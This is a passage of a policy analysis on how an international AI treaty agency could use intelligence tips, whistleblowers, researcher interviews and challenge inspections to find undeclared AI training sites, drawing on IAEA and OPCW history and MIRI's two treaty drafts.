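The Iranian case began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group publicly announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Journalists later reported that Israeli intelligence might have given the group its information. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and established over the following months that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006.

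The IAEA relied more on secret documents in the next stage. In 2005 the United States began showing it material on alleged Iranian weapons research, and other governments added their own. By November 2011 the IAEA had information from more than ten states and judged it credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

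The argument reopened in 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of documents from Iran. Israel gave material from this archive to the IAEA, and in September Netanyahu complained that the IAEA had not asked Iran a single question about it. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, answered that the IAEA took no information at face value.

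In 2020 the IAEA requested access to two undeclared locations in Iran. Maslov and Ustinov quote Iran's reply that papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not oblige it to answer. In June the IAEA's Board called on Iran to cooperate, with Russia and China voting against and seven states abstaining. Iran let inspectors in later that year, and their samples from both locations contained uranium particles.

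Iran could still call the documents forged, but it now had to explain the uranium in those samples. The investigation continued for almost five more years. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

An AI agency might not get such a second chance. Uranium particles can remain in a building for decades, whereas an operator can erase training logs or remove chips within days. The agency would have to act on a tip much faster, or rely on evidence that is harder to destroy, such as shipping records and the memories of people who worked there.

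### Syria, 2007–2011

In Syria, intelligence services told the IAEA about a suspected reactor too late for it to inspect the building intact. Israel and the United States had intelligence about the site, at Dair Alzour in the eastern desert, by spring 2007, but neither informed the IAEA before Israel bombed the building that September. The United States gave the IAEA its evidence, including photographs taken inside the building, in April 2008. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, criticised both the delay and the bombing.

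Syria cleared the site before inspectors arrived in June 2008. The inspectors found uranium particles, but Syria refused most of their later requests. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month, by 17 votes to 6, but the Security Council took no action.

A reactor takes years to build, so inspectors could have visited this one while it was still standing, but the governments that knew about it preferred to stay free to choose their own response. They might want the same freedom with an undeclared data centre that they hoped to sabotage or keep watching.

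### The objection to "intelligence-driven" safeguards

The IAEA calls its approach "information-driven". By the end of 2012, Russian diplomats had been criticising it as "intelligence-driven" for several years. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, writes that Moscow worried that bad information could provide cover for American interference in countries where Russia had allies and interests. Hibbs adds that many of the senior IAEA staff who guided the changes had previously worked in American government laboratories and agencies.

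A leak in 2012 showed why the worry was reasonable. The Associated Press published a graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion. Officials from a country critical of Iran had supplied it, hoping to strengthen the case for stopping Iran's programme. Outside physicists soon found a large error in the graph. Hibbs concluded from conversations with well-placed people that the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine.

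Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, report that Russia proposed that the IAEA take a tip into account in planning inspections, and especially in drawing conclusions, only if the agency was ready to defend the information in an open discussion with member states. This seems a good rule for conclusions, because a state should be able to answer the evidence against it. But it would exclude most secret tips from the planning of inspections, because intelligence services share them on condition that the IAEA does not discuss them openly.

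Russia has also used this channel. In the early 1990s it disclosed information about South Africa's former weapons programme, and in 2002 it gave the IAEA information that cast doubt on American claims about Iraq, according to Hibbs. The second case is a good argument for accepting tips from more than one side.

*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026) includes an interview with Tariq Rauf, who once headed the IAEA's office for verification and security policy. Rauf explains that a state may report another's black-market purchases on condition that the IAEA neither shows the information to the accused state nor names the supplier. He argues that the IAEA cannot independently verify such intelligence. It can use the tip to ask questions, but needs further evidence before it does more.

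Rauf thinks this reliance helped to politicise the IAEA. Other pressures made the politicisation worse. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget, and many people saw Amano as close to Washington. Attacks on Iran in June 2025 and around the start of March 2026 came soon after IAEA reports, so some observers assumed the reports had prompted them. Rauf rejects that interpretation but acknowledges that the timing damages the IAEA.

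Inspectors rarely find a large hidden programme without outside help. Maslov and Ustinov list the six states that the Board has reported for non-compliance, and say that information from third parties lay behind almost all of these decisions. The table shows how each case began.

| State and year of report | What first exposed the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Defectors and foreign intelligence after the Gulf War | UN and IAEA inspectors dismantled the programme |
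| Romania, 1992 | Its own new government | Romania cooperated, and the matter ended there |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA samples, then American satellite images | A freeze from 1994, then a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya's own admission, after talks with Britain and the United States | Libya gave up its programme |
| Iran, 2006 | An exiled opposition group | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, attacks in 2025 and 2026 |
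| Syria, 2011 | Israeli and American intelligence | No action by the Security Council |

The Russian account overstates the role of tips a little. Romania reported itself, and in North Korea the IAEA's samples revealed the first discrepancy. The IAEA has also learned of smaller breaches without tips. South Korea declared its own unreported enrichment experiments in 2004, and IAEA staff noticed some of Egypt's unreported work in published papers. But inspectors did not discover any of the large hidden programmes by visiting declared sites alone. Acton acknowledges that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the services and the inspectors.

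The case for accepting tips is at least as strong for AI, since the buildings are more ordinary and the evidence disappears sooner. An agency could reasonably use tips to decide where to look and what to ask. Before accusing a state, it should have some evidence that it gathered itself or that the state can examine.

### Article X in the two MIRI drafts

The article on intelligence has the same number and almost the same wording in MIRI's two drafts. In both, the division that consolidates information receives what member states' services choose to send it. Both drafts encourage but do not require states to cooperate in watching countries outside the agreement, and neither requires a state to hand over a particular finding.

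The September text, by MIRI, treats all members alike in this respect. In the November text, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, based on their existing intelligence services. The technical body must give both countries all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them.

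The paper predicts that both powers will insist on checking each other independently. This is probably right, because neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to stake its security on an international official's summary. Giving both the same data would also let them argue about its meaning without first arguing about who had seen it.

However, the clause could discourage everyone else from sharing. If Japan reported an undeclared site in China, or Brazil reported one in the United States, the technical body would have to pass the tip to the accused government, which could then move the chips and look for the leak. The service that supplied the tip could not use originator control to stop the body from passing it on.

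The clause also conflicts with the protection of insiders. Another paragraph of the same article requires the technical body to keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. The clause covers information the body receives, so if a Chinese engineer reported on a Chinese laboratory, the body would have to send the engineer's name to Beijing despite its duty to protect it. The draft does not specify which paragraph takes priority. An exception for whistleblowers' identities and for tips about the two powers themselves would resolve the conflict, although each power would then have to accept that the body knew things about it that the power itself did not know.

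### Should the agency have its own spies?

Neither draft gives the agency its own intelligence service. Scher and colleagues argue that creating a self-sufficient service good enough to give states the assurance they would need would be unprecedented. They also argue that it seems unnecessary, because superintelligence would threaten every state, which already gives each one a strong incentive to watch for it.

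The lack of precedent is a good argument against using secret agents and intercepted calls, but a weaker one against other kinds of collection. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network continuously collects its own data and the IAEA buys satellite images, and neither practice required any state to accept foreign spies.

Cost is another argument against an international AI agency doing its own spying. The request for the main US intelligence budget for 2027 was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. That covers every subject, not only AI, but the IAEA's whole regular budget is only a little over €400 million a year. An AI agency with a similar budget could not build a worldwide espionage service, and trying to would leave little money for inspectors.

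The argument from incentives is less convincing. A state that fears superintelligence has good reason to watch its rivals, but not necessarily to tell an agency what it sees. Syria and Pakistan are counterexamples. US intelligence followed Pakistan's progress towards a bomb in the 1980s, but the US government kept certifying that Pakistan did not have one, because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A government might protect an ally's AI programme in the same way. The incentive would also be weaker for states that do not share MIRI's view of the danger.

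The intelligence services best able to monitor AI programmes belong to the states with the largest ones. The United States and China would have good reason to report on each other but not on themselves, and smaller members might have no source other than these two countries' services. An agency without spies therefore needs its own strong programme of overt collection, with purchased images, trade data, scientific papers and a direct channel for insiders. It could then notice when a service's report conflicted with its own evidence, or when nobody had reported a site that should have attracted attention.

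Another reason to avoid spying is that states are unlikely to admit inspectors they suspect of working for a secret service, as happened after American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq for espionage.

### What informants have revealed

Insiders have exposed programmes that looked harmless from outside. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described a vast Soviet biological weapons programme inside an officially civilian organisation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons, and Western services had failed to grasp the scale of its violation. Another senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov, left in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

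Secret biological weapons programmes are probably the closest historical parallel to a secret AI programme. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines can resemble one that grows them for weapons, just as a data centre serving customers can resemble one training a forbidden model. In both cases, an insider can explain what the facility is used for, which images cannot show.

A defection can also lead inspectors to documents. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it quickly admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missiles, and led inspectors to a large store of papers on his farm. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true, but governments paid less attention to this claim. He returned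 to Iraq in February 1996 after a promise of forgiveness, and gunmen killed him within days.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Nuclear experts could use them to estimate the size of Israel's arsenal. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret he revealed was not a breach of it. AI insiders would be in a similar position today because no treaty limits what their employers may train.

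### Protection and asylum

MIRI's treaty drafts would protect employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who, in good faith, provide credible information about a violation, as well as their family members and close associates. Employers and governments could not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them for it, and a non-disclosure agreement could not prevent a protected report. Mistreating a whistleblower would also violate the treaty.

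These rules would go beyond nuclear practice. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards do not protect an informant from retaliation by his own government. Existing AI laws do not provide this protection either. California's law protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks within the company or to state or federal authorities, but not those who report to an international body. An American engineer who sent details of a training run to a foreign inspector could be charged with revealing trade secrets.

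A treaty could fix this for companies in countries with independent courts. It would help much less in a secret government programme, where the state that should protect the whistleblower is the one breaking the rules. Both drafts therefore require member states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and help leaving safely.

US law offers precedents for resettling AI whistleblowers. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to 100 people a year, with their immediate families, into the country when this served national security. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. The 1951 Refugee Convention might also cover AI whistleblowers, but Scher and colleagues think it might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement.

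The country that grants asylum would affect how people interpret an insider's report. If a Chinese researcher flew to Washington with evidence, the Chinese government would call her a defector and accuse the CIA of recruiting her. It might be better if countries without a large AI programme agreed in advance to take such people. But asylum helps only those who can leave, and a government running a secret project would probably take away its researchers' passports.

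Rewards for whistleblowers are harder to justify. Scher and colleagues consider them but note that states may see this as paying their citizens to defect. Rewards would also give people a reason to exaggerate. Covering lost income and relocation costs seems safer than rewarding successful accusations.

### Interviewing five thousand researchers

An agency can seek out insiders instead of waiting for them to come forward. Under the November draft, the United States and China would interview people who have worked on restricted research or now work in related areas, and the technical body would coordinate the interviews. Members could also track where such researchers are employed, and auditors from both countries could work inside high-risk organisations. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful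 work and kept them in touch with colleagues abroad.

The number of people seems manageable. Scher and colleagues counted the contributors named in announcements or papers for six models:

| Model | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

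They raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little information. The group that matters most may be far smaller. They cite the head of an Amazon laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model.

The estimate is rough because some contributors have probably changed jobs and companies have different rules about whom they name. The three Chinese models account for only a fifth of the names, and nobody working in a secret military laboratory would appear. Companies have also hired many more people since these lists came out, so 5,000 may now be too low. A broader count would be much larger, since about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

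Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would mean about 22 interviews a day over 230 working days. If one team could do three a day, the agency would need eight teams, not counting time for travel and translation. Interviewing 70,000 people would take about a hundred teams. The smaller programme is affordable, and because everyone would have a private interview, nobody would attract suspicion by attending one.

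Privacy is the weak point of the November draft. It lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would reveal a government secret in front of a government official. In 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to speak to Iraqi scientists alone and even to take them abroad with their families, but many scientists still asked for a witness or a tape recorder, probably because they feared that their government would suspect them of talking. An independent observer approved by both sides might prevent misconduct without frightening the researcher as much.

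The size of a secret project affects the chance that someone will report it. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of reporting in a given year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of the 200 people on a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting to the agency, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. This falls to 18% if the project has only 20 people, or if it has 200 people who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting. The lower figure may be more realistic for a state programme, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. The agency could raise the chance of a report by making its channel safer and better known.

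If AI systems take over more of AI research, a project that once needed 200 people might need 20, and fewer people would know enough to report it. Insiders are therefore likely to be most useful as sources while AI development still depends on large teams.

### False and planted reports

Most mistaken reports would probably be honest. A technician may see unfamiliar equipment and assume it is illegal. Because most data centres would be legal, even a low rate of error could produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose there are 1,000 legal sites and two undeclared ones. If each legal site has a 2% chance of producing a false report in a year, and each undeclared site has a 50% chance of producing a true one, the agency should expect 20 false reports and one true one.

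Some reports would be fabricated. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed around 2000 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence restricted access to him, and American analysts worked mostly from summaries of his interviews. The United States repeated his claim to the Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted that he had made it up. Asylum can give people a reason to lie, so the agency should not make protection depend on how dramatic an accusation is. It should protect informants who report in good faith, even when they are wrong.

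A company or a rival government could also plant a report to disrupt a competitor's work or get inspectors into its data centre. Forging the evidence has become easy, because current AI models can write plausible emails and computer logs in minutes. The agency should give more weight to details that a forger would find hard to obtain. For example, an informant might supply the serial numbers of 50 chips. If factory records showed that the chips existed, and no state had declared them, the report would deserve urgent attention. A forger with access to stolen shipping records could still pass this test, so the agency should also look for signs of the site itself.

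An agency can check intelligence more easily when it has the original evidence. Early in 2003 the IAEA received copies of letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff compared the names and dates with public information and found that one letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office years before. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the United States and its allies invaded, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. If the IAEA had received only a summary that hid the names and dates to protect a source, it could not have caught the mistake.

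## From reports to a finding and an inspection

Suppose an intelligence service tells the agency that a building at certain coordinates probably contains more than 10,000 AI chips, but the state has declared nothing there. The agency has to judge whether the tip is true and whether to send inspectors, possibly while the chips are running.

The best existing model for judging evidence is the IAEA's yearly evaluation of each state. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues describe how a state evaluation group assesses everything relevant that the IAEA knows about one country and writes a report. A director approves the findings, a committee discusses them and makes recommendations, and the Director General reports the conclusions to the Board of Governors. An AI agency could keep these layers of review for its yearly conclusions, but it would need a much faster route for tips.

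### How the agency would handle a tip

Staff would first log the tip, recording when it arrived, who supplied it, its exact wording and any conditions on its use. They should also keep the tips they later reject, so that the agency can work out a few years later how often each supplier was right.

Analysts would then rate the source and the information. Many intelligence services grade these separately, with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't tell. Separate grades are useful because a reliable source can repeat a false rumour. If a service has hidden its source's identity, the agency can grade only the service, and even a service with an excellent record may be relying on a new, untested source.

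The next step is to compare the tip with the agency's other information. IAEA analysts prepare for this by working out how a state could get material for a bomb. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract plutonium from them at a secret site. The IAEA aims to detect each step. Familiar inspection methods cover the plant and the reactor, while environmental samples and published research may reveal the secret work.

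For AI, the steps might be to divert or smuggle chips, install them with power and cooling, bring in the code and data, and start the run. The first two should leave traces such as gaps in the chip register, odd customs records or a new substation. If a tip describes a finished site but the register shows no missing chips, either the tip or the register must be wrong.

Before approaching the state, the analysts should list innocent explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of power but needs little networking between its machines. A reseller's warehouse may hold thousands of boxed chips and draw almost no power. A legal site may also be missing from the register because of a clerical error. For underground sites, Scher and Thiergart warn that remote methods alone may not distinguish a data centre from other construction.

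The agency would then ask the state to explain. The chemical weapons treaty gives a state up to ten days to answer, while the nuclear test-ban treaty gives it 48 hours. In the November draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They chose half the chemical weapons treaty's deadline because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. Asking also alerts a guilty state, so the agency should have images of the site taken before it asks.

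Finally, the agency would decide whether to close the case, keep watching, ask for more information or propose an inspection. The test-ban treaty leaves the political judgement of whether a country has broken the basic ban entirely to governments, and its technical staff may not state any conclusion on the question.

### What a second report is worth

Analysts can use a short calculation to keep their confidence in proportion to the evidence. All the figures here are invented. Before the tip arrives, they think there is a 5% chance that an undeclared site exists in the area, which is the same as odds of 1 to 19. They also judge that such a report is seven times likelier if the site exists than if it doesn't. The rule for combining the two is:

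new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the report is if the site exists

One report raises the odds to 7 to 19, a probability of about 27%. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by seven again.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance that the site exists |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 7 to 19 | 27% |
| Two independent reports | 49 to 19 | 72% |
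| Two reports from one hidden origin | 7 to 19 | 27% |
| Two reports, with an even chance of one origin | 9 to 19 | 32% |

If both services heard the story from the same engineer, the second report adds nothing and the chance stays at 27%. An analyst who doesn't know the reports share a source would put it at 72%. So when services keep their sources secret, the agency can't tell a probable site from an improbable one.

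The last row covers an analyst who thinks a shared origin is as likely as not. Her estimate is 32%, much closer to the 27% for a shared origin than to the 72% for independent sources. This follows if, for example, a source produces a report 35% of the time when there is a site and 5% of the time when there isn't. When there is no site, two independent sources would both be wrong once in 400 cases, but one bad source would mislead both services once in 20. Matching false reports are therefore far more likely to come from a single bad source. If the two services told the agency only whether their reports had the same origin, and nothing else about their sources, that could be more useful than pages of extra detail.

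The result also depends on the starting chance. If that were 20% instead of 5%, one report would raise it to 64%. An analyst who distrusts a government could therefore reach a damning conclusion from evidence that would barely count against an ally.

IAEA members argued about a similar problem in 2012, when several states objected to the way the IAEA adapted its safeguards to each country, and some feared politically motivated conclusions. Hibbs and colleagues report that the IAEA later listed six factors it considers, including a state's nuclear facilities, technical capacity and record of cooperation. The IAEA also said that its analysis of possible routes to a bomb does not involve judging a state's intentions. An AI agency could likewise limit its starting figures to factors such as chip stocks, spare power and past errors in declarations.

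### False alarms and missed cases

The IAEA has traditionally tried to maximise the probability of detecting a diversion and minimise the probability of a false alarm. These aims conflict, because an agency that investigates weaker signs will find more hidden sites but also disturb more innocent people. Under the invented figures, if the agency made 20 inspections, each after a single report, it would expect to find about five sites and to find nothing about 15 times. If it waited for two independent reports before each inspection, it would expect to find a site in about 14 of the 20, but it would never visit sites that only one person had reported.

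A false alarm can do harm even when it ends peacefully. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The dispute threatened the 1994 freeze on the country's plutonium production. An American team entered the site in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels. By then the suspicion had been public for about nine months, so sceptics could still argue that North Korea had used the time to clear the site.

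Syria's chemical weapons are an example of the opposite error. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and by 2016 it seemed to have eliminated its declared programme under international supervision. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that an OPCW team sent to Syria in May 2026 found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

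The OPCW had long had doubts about Syria's declaration. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News report, notes that since 2014 the OPCW had been unable to confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. A July 2025 OPCW statement (OPCW, 2025) describes the former authorities as having "continuously, but unsuccessfully, tried to mislead" its staff about the programme's extent. Finding the weapons was much harder than suspecting a gap, and happened only after a new government had taken power, assisted 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

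### Why absence is harder to prove

Finding one room full of undeclared chips is enough to prove that a state has hidden something, but to show that it has hidden nothing, the agency would have to rule out every place where the chips could be. Continuing the example, suppose two independent reports have raised the chance that a site exists from 5% to 72%, and a search of the area would find a real site 60% of the time. One failed search lowers the chance only to 51%, and it would take five independent failed searches to bring it below 5%. In practice the searches would not be fully independent, because a site that is well hidden from one satellite is probably well hidden from the next.

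Chip accounts set only a loose upper limit on what could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. By its estimate, they could trace much of the rest too, leaving on the order of a million untraced. A million H100s in one place, running at 40% utilisation, could pass MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in 42 minutes. According to the paper, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but the possibility can't be fully ruled out.

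Some hiding places would defeat most of the available methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies underwater data centres, well-guarded sites and training spread over many small clusters as likely to be difficult for inspectors. It also suggests checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. The absence of a power line wouldn't rule out a data centre, because a site could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. They also estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same capacity would need half the power after about eighteen months.

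The IAEA learned to word its conclusions accordingly. In its statement for 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, it admitted that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared sites. In its report for 1999, it said for the first time that it had found "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material or activities in a state, but it could say this of only two states. By 2018 it had extended this conclusion to 70 of the 182 states where it applied safeguards. All 70 had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

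Readers can learn little from a finding of "no indication" unless they know how hard the IAEA looked and what it would have missed. Hibbs and colleagues point out that the IAEA expresses its performance at declared facilities as a probability of detecting a diversion within a set time. They ask for more information about how it measures its performance in ruling out undeclared activity. An AI agency could do better by publishing the size of the smallest site it would expect to find. For example, it might say that it would probably have noticed a site with 100,000 chips in a given country but could easily have missed one with 5,000.

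### Who can order an inspection

If questions don't settle the matter, someone has to decide whether to send inspectors. The table compares the rules in two treaties and the two MIRI drafts.

| | Chemical weapons treaty | Nuclear test-ban treaty | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for a request | All appropriate information | Data from the monitoring network, NTM or both | Credible information | Credible information |
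| Vote | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours | At least 30 votes in favour within 96 hours | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Can the accused state vote? | No | No | Yes, if on the council | Yes, if on the council |
| Access | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | Team reaches the country within six days of the request | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
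| Limit on numbers | None, but states must avoid unfounded requests | One at a time in any state | 20 a year in each state | 20 a year in each state |
| Status | In force since 1997 | Not in force | Proposal | Proposal |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a requested inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the council's 51 members. FAS's *Article IV*, an American commentary on the test-ban treaty, explains that the negotiators called these approaches "red light" and "green light". Some countries wanted inspections to proceed unless the council stopped them, while others wanted the council to vote in favour first, in some cases by two-thirds, and they compromised on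 requiring 30 votes in favour.

The negotiators also disagreed about what evidence to allow. Some states wanted to exclude information from NTM, because countries with better satellites and sensors could use it selectively. The United States insisted on including it. The final text allows data from the treaty's own monitoring network, "relevant technical information" that states obtain by NTM in line with international law, or both. An insider's account on its own fits neither category. This may be acceptable for nuclear explosions, which sensors can detect by their seismic waves, but an AI agency with the same rule would have to ignore some of its best leads. Both MIRI drafts avoid this problem by allowing any credible information, including analysis by the agency's own staff.

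The drafts differ mainly in the vote needed to approve an inspection. In MIRI's September text, eight of the fifteen council members could approve one, and an accused member could not stop it alone. The November text requires consensus. The United States and China, the only initial council members, have the largest AI programmes, and each could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. The rule would therefore work only against smaller countries.

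Barring the accused state from voting, as both treaties do, would remove this veto. In a council of two, however, it would let each power order inspections of the other at will, up to the limit of 20 a year. Washington and Beijing might find that hard to accept, but the chemical treaty gives its members a similar right with no yearly limit. The parties could also agree to treat a blocked inspection as evidence. If a guilty state were three times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, a refusal would raise the 72% in the earlier example to 89%. A refusal would not be proof, because an innocent state might also refuse in order to protect military secrets.

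An approved inspection could still stall over who is on the team. In both drafts, the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must each approve the team, so the agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready. But if the agency's own analysts had prompted the inspection, there would be no requesting state, and the drafts don't specify who would approve the team in its place. The Chemical Weapons Convention is simpler. The OPCW's Director-General picks the team, which can't include nationals of the requesting or inspected state.

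### From the border to the server room

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for 12 hours' notice of an inspection, but the real delay is longer. Under the timetable in *Part X*, the inspected state can dispute the site's boundary after the team lands, and can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. According to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, inspectors at a declared site with an agreed boundary can start 27 hours after landing. In the slowest case they start after 108 hours, or four and a half days. The bureau's rules limit the inspection itself to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

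While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. These checks suit chemical weapons, which are bulky and leave residue, but a trained model would be much easier to remove. The chemical treaty exempts people leaving on foot and in private cars from inspection, so an employee could walk out with the model on a portable drive. Both MIRI drafts close this gap by allowing officials to inspect people as well as vehicles. Their inspection rules don't mention network cables, though a one-terabyte model could be sent over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. The rules for an AI inspection should therefore require the site to preserve its network logs, and perhaps to disconnect from outside networks, from the moment the state receives notice.

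Another rule in the chemical treaty lets the host cover equipment, log off computer systems and switch off data displays to protect unrelated secrets. This would be a poor fit for AI, because in a data centre it could hide exactly what the inspectors came to see. The treaty also allows inspectors to choose a percentage of buildings, or parts of a sensitive building, at random. They could choose server racks the same way, and examine a few in detail instead of all of them superficially.

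### A power that nobody has used

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the chemical weapons treaty entered into force, and July 2025. No state had requested an investigation of alleged use, the treaty's other emergency procedure, either. Over the previous decade, the OPCW had instead carried out special missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain under other arrangements. The IAEA's nearest equivalent, the special inspection, has also been rare. Romania invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

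Governments have accused each other of violating the chemical weapons treaty without using their right to demand an inspection. A state that demands one reveals something about what it knows, invites a demand in return, and looks foolish if the team finds nothing. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but the record can't show this, and it evidently didn't deter Syria. Some officials and analysts have long worried that the right will lose its deterrent effect if no one uses it.

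Lack of use also affects readiness. The OPCW trains inspectors for these missions, but at the end of May 2025, 51 of its 193 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. Inspectors can normally serve only seven years, which makes it harder to keep experienced people, although the OPCW can now rehire some.

The MIRI drafts limit inspections to 20 a year. The test-ban talks of the early 1960s stalled over this kind of quota, but 20 would be generous if states behaved as they have under the chemical treaty. An AI agency might do better to use some of these inspections every year, including at sites where it expects to find nothing. A visit would then be less of an accusation, and the inspectors would get practice.

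### How much warning remains

An inspection can stop a project only if the team arrives before the project is finished. The useful warning is:

warning = time the project still needs − (time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to gain access)

The IAEA's detection goals reflect how long a state would need to make a bomb from different materials. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Even one month can be too long, because a state could make bomb components from separated plutonium in less time.

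For AI, the table assumes that the agency notices a run seven days after it starts. The table then allows five days for the state to explain, one for the council to vote and one to gain access. The count of days begins at the start of the run in the first three rows and at the start of construction in the last. All the chips are H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Project | Time needed | Time to detect | Confirm, decide and gain access | Useful warning |
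|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 installed chips | 3 days | 7 days | 7 days | −11 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 installed chips | 29 days | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 installed chips | 289 days | 7 days | 7 days | 275 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips in a building that takes a year to construct, noticed halfway through | 368 days | 183 days | 7 days | 178 days |

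In the first case, the inspectors arrive eleven days after the run ends. In the second, they arrive about two weeks before it ends, but they would be too late if the agency took a month to detect the run, which is the time the IAEA allows itself for plutonium. If better algorithms meant that developers needed only a third as much computation a year later, the 29-day run would take less than ten days, and the inspectors would arrive about four days after it finished.

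Earlier detection would help more than faster procedures. Replacing the one-day vote and one-day access with the chemical treaty's slowest timetable would shorten the warning by about three days. The first and last rows describe the same training run, but the agency gains more than six months of warning by noticing the building before the chips are switched on.

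## What sharing gives away and how to protect it

An agency needs early, detailed information to notice a data centre before anyone switches on its chips, and much of that information would be just as useful to others. An air force, for example, could choose targets from the same register of data centres that inspectors would use to plan visits.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Two rivals could often save money by negotiating the outcome an arms race would give them, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by letting its rival inspect. But the rival also learns other things from an inspection, such as how to attack the base it is inspecting.

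Their model has two states. One may arm in secret, and the other monitors it and can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A deal has to meet two conditions. First, cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discount on future gains, this condition is:

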